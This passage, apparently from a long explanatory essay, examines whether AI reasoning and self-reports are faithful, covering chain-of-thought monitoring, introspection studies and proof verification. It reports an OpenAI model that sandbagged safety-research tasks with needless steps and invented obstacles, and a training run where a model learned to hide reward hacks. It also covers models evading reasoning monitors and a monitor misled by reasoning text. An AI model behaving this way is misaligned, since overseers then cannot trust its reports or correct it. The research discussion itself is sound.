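Astra also controlled the text of its reasoning far better than earlier models. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions on how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI asked for alternating capital and lowercase letters, GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the instruction and then broke it, while Astra complied from the first word and solved the physics problem correctly.

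This time, control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what researchers had reported in March. OpenAI was still investigating why, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it.

Models told to hide their reasoning from a monitor can sometimes do so, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while working on a coding task. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. The result fits the theory of serial steps well, though the amount of work a model needs to write down is shrinking.

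### A monitor misled by more text

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

The card also includes a result from AISI that seems to contradict OpenAI's 2025 study. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security task. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought.

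The reasoning may have provided a plausible excuse for actions that the monitor would otherwise have flagged. AISI also says that models from the same family may share blind spots. This possibility was harder to check because OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. The card doesn't give the number of records or explain the worse result, so the result is weak evidence about monitoring in general. But it does show that an evaluator can become less accurate when it is also given a model's reasoning.

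### Did Astra's architecture contribute?

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer, another name for a model with recurrent depth. TNW (2026) mentions reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company had deliberately made the model's reasoning less visible to improve its abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

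In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the change in Astra's controllability. The Stack reported this as a denial that architecture had caused the whole decline in monitorability, but OpenAI's statement was only about controllability.

OpenAI's own November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), used two indirect measures of monitorability, how well a model can work without a chain of thought and how well it can control the text of one. It found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to work without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase its control over the text. Inc. Russia, which says the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, lists architecture among the causes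 of the decline, along with training methods and efforts to save computation.

OpenAI's two statements are compatible, because the September denial is about control and the November finding is about work done without writing. But the system card also reports that Astra's control and its ability to work without writing increased together, so a change in architecture that improved that ability might have indirectly affected control. The November study is good evidence that architecture can reduce a model's need to write, but it doesn't establish how much architecture contributed to Astra's decline.

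Wang and colleagues also found a cause that doesn't require any unusual design. Models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training can do more without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. The first stage of training makes models better at predicting text, so developers can't easily avoid the effect while continuing to improve models this way.

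The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it out. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier Claude models.

But control has not risen steadily from one model to the next. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any newer model. Nobody noticed when Google released it, because the test did not yet exist. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

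### Training the reasoning itself

Developers can make matters worse by rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run in which the reward also depended on the chain of thought. Reward hacks are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, and the share that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions also became more common, so the model had mainly learned to write less about hacking. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

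Training may also be able to restore monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't trained against one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three.

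It is less clear that this method makes the text more faithful. If the bank's model wrote "this applicant is too risky" before every refusal and never before an approval, its reasoning would predict its decisions perfectly, but Marta still wouldn't learn how her postcode affected the decision. The method would be more useful for predicting what the model is about to do than for explaining its decision to an applicant.

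### The same work under another label

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's outputs to detect an influence that its written reasoning omits. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's report of one such case. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety tasks, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

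OpenAI then built a coding evaluation with matched tasks, described either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities, and graded the results against a list of requirements that Astra couldn't see. Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this difference.

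A single session would not have revealed this, because poor work on a hard task looks much like an honest failure. The comparison works like resubmitting Marta's file with a different postcode. If the tasks were otherwise well matched, the description made a difference, whatever Astra wrote about it.

The comparison doesn't explain why the description mattered. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He suggests that it may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly. This explanation fits two other observations. An added instruction to be careful made the gap about 50% larger, and Astra's reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt before it did poor work. A monitor looking for a plan to sabotage the research would probably have missed such a doubt.

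## Can a system, or a person, report its own reasons?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one method but described a different one. Similarly, psychologists since the 1970s have recorded people giving confident, plausible but false accounts of their own decisions.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all of them denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

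Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain a choice, they rely on general theories about what tends to cause such choices. In another experiment that supports this idea, they gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed most of what the readers reported.

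The stockings experiment is weaker evidence about individuals than about the group. Someone who chose the left-most pair was probably right to deny that its position had helped it, and some of those who chose the right-most pair would have chosen it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking silly, and that another factor may have mattered more to some people than the one being studied.

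Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. That seems fair, since a shopper might truthfully report that she chose a pair because it seemed softer, without knowing that its position had made it seem softer.

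### Defending the wrong face

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of these swaps immediately, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned later. Most of the time they defended a choice they had not made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

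The main criticism is that participants may have forgotten a trivial choice. Someone who likes both faces can also honestly say what she likes about the one in front of her. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people make up their reasons for choices they actually made. But Johansson and colleagues found few differences between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices, so a listener would struggle to tell whether someone was reporting how they decided or constructing an explanation afterwards.

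### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard. We accept explanations from people in terms of their beliefs and aims, and we don't ask a judge what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form. On this view, if a human loan officer could satisfy Marta by citing her two defaults, the bank shouldn't also have to reveal its model's inner workings.

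One reply is that we have other ways of dealing with people. Marta can question the officer, and the bank can discipline him if he lies. She also has a lifetime's experience of people like him, so she may suspect a prejudice he doesn't mention. That experience doesn't prepare her for a model that counts 30 letters correctly but miscounts 29.

Another reply is that we can run tests on machines that we can't run on people. The bank can copy its model and rerun Marta's file with a different postcode in seconds, but it can't make its officer forget her and judge the file afresh. Engineers can also examine the copy's activations. It seems fair to ask for this evidence only for the machine, because we can't get it for a person. Zerilli and colleagues' argument is more persuasive against demands for a complete account of a system's internals, which nobody can give for a brain or a large neural network.

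### What could a model know about itself?

A correct self-report isn't enough to show that a model has looked inward. Philosophers say people have privileged access to some of their mental states. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as well, so the first model probably didn't have privileged access to it.

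The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

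A stricter test is to change a model's internal state in a known way, ask the model about it, and check whether its report changes too. Jack Lindsey (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using concept injection. He recorded Claude's activations when it was asked about a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its residual stream in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

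At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also tested several less interesting explanations:

- The injection might make the model say yes to anything. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.
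- The model might infer the concept from its own text. He counted a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept.
- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random patterns had to be stronger to work at all, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

The model failed in the other 80% of trials, and it needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

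Another of his experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. Researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before that word, it was more likely to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect. Claude therefore seems to check its reply against a stored state from before it answered, and altering that state can fool it.

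### Injected thoughts or general oddness?

Attempts to repeat the detection experiment on other models have had mixed results. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections increased how often small models reported an injected thought, but equally increased how often they said yes to questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The models' apparent introspection was entirely a bias towards saying yes, which Lindsey's control had ruled out for Opus 4.1.

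The effect is more robust in larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey) found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it learns after its initial training on text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also reproduced detection in large models with public weights. But these models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying what it was, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

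Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the only unusual trials in Lindsey's design are those in which the model's internal state is altered. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Both models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference when the researchers added an option for reporting a manipulated prompt. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported an injection at all.

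Singh and colleagues conclude only that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the results, not that these models are incapable of introspection. They couldn't test Claude, because outsiders can't alter its activations. Lindsey had himself suggested that an anomaly-detection mechanism might be responsible. Such a mechanism would still respond to something inside the model, but a system could notice that something is odd without knowing why it refused a loan.

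### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing reports of reasons. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

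score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the attribute's value on a common scale. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and that two flats are otherwise equal. A flat scoring 1 for height and 0.5 for area gets 80 − 20 = 60. One scoring 0.5 and 0 gets 40, so he takes the first.

The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used each model's answers to new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model couldn't work this out from its earlier choices, because these conversations didn't include them. Common sense wouldn't help much either, since the weights were random and as likely to favour low ceilings as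 high ones.

They then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves. These are the correlations between the reported weights and those the models used, where 1 is a perfect match:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
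| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, while 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, because learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them correctly.

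*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with public weights and found that good decisions don't guarantee accurate self-reports. At one point in training, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights also chose well, but their reports tended to point in the wrong direction.

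Atkinson and colleagues also looked for internal signs that a report and a choice share a cause. They trained 32 pairs of models, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each, and measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of weights averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are identical. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't yet certify an individual model. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator", a model whose account is true but does not come from the process it describes.

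### Training explanations to match behaviour

If training can improve self-reports, developers could make accurate reporting a goal. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to name injected concepts, including some it had not encountered in training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general method, which scores a model's answers together instead of one at a time. In one version, training maximises

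ordinary performance + λ × average consistency,

where consistency is 0 if a set of answers fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets how much this matters. If λ is 0.5 and 40% of the sets are inconsistent, the model loses 0.2.

For a loan, the program could take the model's explanation, change the factor it gives as decisive and run the file again. If the explanation cites Marta's defaults but the model still refuses her without them, the model loses a point for consistency. Training can then change either the explanation or the behaviour so that they match. If a model uses postcodes but its explanations deny it, training could make the explanations disclose this, which would help the bank investigate its past refusals. It could instead stop the model from using postcodes, which would help future applicants from Marta's district.

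Somebody still has to choose which answers to compare. Removing the defaults would not reveal the influence of a postcode that the explanation never mentioned, so the bank would also have to vary the postcode. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might satisfy the measure with overcautious answers that are consistent but unhelpful, so they also reward ordinary performance. They accept that consistency may reduce a model's ability somewhat, and they cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

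Applying such training to a chain of thought carries a further risk, since Google's test with Gemini 4 Argon showed that rewards can teach a model not to mention its reward hacks. Plunkett and colleagues suggest training models to describe their decisions in answer to separate questions, which might make the chain of thought more faithful without rewarding its text directly, but they have not tested this.

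## Can reasoning be checked step by step instead of by its final answer?

Whether a written argument is valid is separate from whether the system used it to reach its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. It had used a different method, but the arithmetic it described was correct. Validity is often easier to check, because the checker needs only the text and not the network's activations.

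### Two errors and a right answer

Suppose Marta's loan would cost her 12 payments of 45 euros and one fee of 60 euros. The total is 12 × 45 + 60 = 600 euros. A model works it out like this:

1. 12 × 45 = 480
2. 480 + 60 + 60 = 600

Both steps are wrong, but the total of 600 euros is correct. The model calculated 12 × 45 as 480 instead of 540, then added the 60-euro fee twice, so the two errors cancel out. Anyone who marks only the total will give full marks. If the fee were 100 euros, the same mistakes would produce 680 euros instead of 640.

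Developers face the same choice when they train a model. Outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two on school word problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed much less labelling. But to get the reasoning right as well, the researchers needed feedback on steps, or a learned judge that gave similar feedback. In the best earlier work, 14.0% of solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning error. The researchers' best methods reduced this to 3.4%.

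Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions, and the researchers trained a second model on these labels to estimate the chance that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these chances. If the second model gave the two steps of the loan calculation 0.1 and 0.2, the solution would score 0.02, even though its total is correct.

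The researchers then had this judge pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Process supervision therefore improved the answers too, which Uesato and colleagues had not found. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to harder problems, a more capable model and far more labels.

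### What reasoning models are trained on now

Developers of reasoning models have mostly rewarded correct final answers rather than correct steps, because a program can check millions of answers with little computation. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, the company rewarded correct answers and a required format. It had tried judging steps but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, or to tell automatically whether one was correct. The model could also exploit flaws in a learned judge. Larger American companies publish less about their training.

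Checking final answers doesn't work when the task is to write a proof. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to score a whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall with minor faults, and 0 if it has a serious error. DeepSeek then used these scores as rewards for the model that wrote the proofs. The verifier could be rewarded for giving the right score even if it invented the errors it listed, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether those errors existed. Grading the finished proof puts less pressure on the chain of thought than grading the chain of thought directly.

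Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that a program can check, so it doesn't need a learned judge. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements. Lean accepts a proof only if every step holds, so rewarding a finished proof also rewards valid steps. Working in Lean is slower, because AlphaProof has to prove a known theorem from scratch if nobody has yet proved it in Lean, while a mathematician could cite it.

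### Marking whole proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that scored highly on final answers could write proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release so that the solutions could not have been in the training data. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced human judges marked each proof out of 7.

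Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model earned less than 5%, although Gemini had matched top human competitors on contests where only the final number is marked. The judges found models dismissing crucial steps as trivial and generalising from a few small cases. Some also boxed a final answer when the problem didn't ask for one, probably a habit from training on boxed answers. Models that the researchers asked to do the marking inflated the scores by up to 20 times.

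These scores were soon out of date. A few months later, according to Dong-A Ilbo, Gemini Deep Think fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal performance. By February 2026, OpenAI was trying a model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. As models improve, it becomes harder to find people who can check their work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

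### A right grid and the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues (2025) marked answers and reasons separately in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as above and below or inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid.

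The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, then sorted the rules into incorrect ones, correct ones that used the intended concept, and correct ones that relied on something else. For instance, the intended rule might be "remove the top object". If the top object in every example is also the one whose colour has the lowest code number, "remove the lowest-numbered colour" fits the examples equally well, but it fails when a puzzle puts that colour at the bottom.

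When OpenAI's o3 was given the grids as text, it solved about three-quarters of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% people solved. But roughly a quarter of its rules were correct but unintended, compared with less than a tenth of people's. When it was given the grids as images, its accuracy fell below a third, even with programming tools. Many of its rules still captured the intended concept, so it often identified the change but couldn't carry it out. Counting correct grids therefore overstated the model's ability at abstraction when the grids were text and understated it when they were images.

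An unintended rule isn't a logical mistake, since nothing in the examples excludes it. The researchers measured how well the models agreed with the people who designed the puzzles, which is reasonable to want from a system that has to handle new cases as people would. The stated rule may also differ from the one the model used, as with any self-report. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model's higher score on the grids alone wouldn't show whether it had stopped using shortcuts.

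### Checking every move

Puzzles solved through a series of moves are easier to check than proofs, because a simulator can test each move against the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, used this method on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

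Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspected that it had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training.

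Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as an author. He later said he had written it largely as a joke, but it made two serious points. First, the solutions for the largest towers were longer than the models could write out. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs take some 328,000 tokens, and Claude's limit was 64,000. Second, the river puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross under certain restrictions, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases.

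Neither point fully explains the models' failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. That is well within the limit, but the models were already failing at that size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river puzzles, models could handle more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they worked in smaller stages.

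A collapse like this can come from a small, constant error rate. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of a flawless solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had separate runs of a model vote on every move, and completed a 20-disc tower, which takes more than a million moves. The Apple results are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not carry out long procedures reliably, but they don't show that the reasoning on shorter problems was an illusion.

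### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians had trouble checking long proofs even before AI began writing them. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way grocers pile oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years of work, twelve referees were only 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

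Lean does the same job for many proofs today. A large program translates the author's shortcuts into a minimal formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic. In the loan calculation, Lean would reject the step 12 × 45 = 480, whatever the total. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that the accounts add up without understanding the business.

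But Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The following looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds without exposing it.

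In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved problem 124 on a list of open questions by Paul Erdős. A proof checker had verified the solution. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem. Without that condition, the result followed from a known theorem. Aristotle's proof was valid, but only for this easier version of the problem, not the one people had cared about.

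A correct formal statement can also be weaker than what was announced. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a famous problem in mathematical physics. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code, released later, establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists who assessed the material mainly checked that the code agreed with the written claims. That leaves open whether those claims solve the intended problem.

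Marta's bank could use Lean to check some steps, such as the repayment total or whether her file meets a written rule. Lean couldn't check a step such as "a steady job makes default less likely", because that depends on how borrowers behave and doesn't follow from definitions.

Lean may also have faults. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs by someone trying to cheat, and recommends stricter checks for them. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models exposed a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. He had not seen an agent exploit one without being asked to, but he built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof of its reliability.

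### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

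None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, but including code doesn't guarantee the main result. Buzzard estimates in Xena that about 45% of the manuscripts had Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but in mid-November nobody had yet tested much of it systematically.

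Even when the Lean code proves the right theorem, it may not support the proof written in the paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who studied the paper because Lean had verified the result would then be relying on an argument that no program had checked.

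At the end of November, there was still no overall verdict on the 722 manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the manuscripts that have not been verified in Lean, which are the majority. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that unformalised results may be wrong.

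Experts also struggle to read them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Such a paper might still be valid, but people can't check it step by step if they can't follow the steps.

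### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had developed with Claude.

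A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) works through four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

1. **Is the formal statement correct?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a peer-reviewed article, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
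2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that exact statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, which also covered a more general version of the hypothesis that Alpöge had proved. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that a second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results without finding an error. The proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland told Scientific American that the probability of an error was "approximately zero", according to Xataka. That seems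 justified, because a false proof would have had to pass many different checkers, some of which have been formally proved reliable.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems. Both versions establish that the hypothesis is true without showing how Claude found the argument. Alpöge's account only outlines the search. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

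People are still working out why the proof succeeds. With the help of several AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account meant to be readable by a number theorist. The version of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

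## Do stated reasons help the people who use or face a decision?

Few people who face an automated decision can examine the system that made it, so most have to rely on the reasons they are given. European and American law both set minimum requirements for those reasons. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested in experiments whether such reasons improve people's judgement or only make them more likely to agree with the system.

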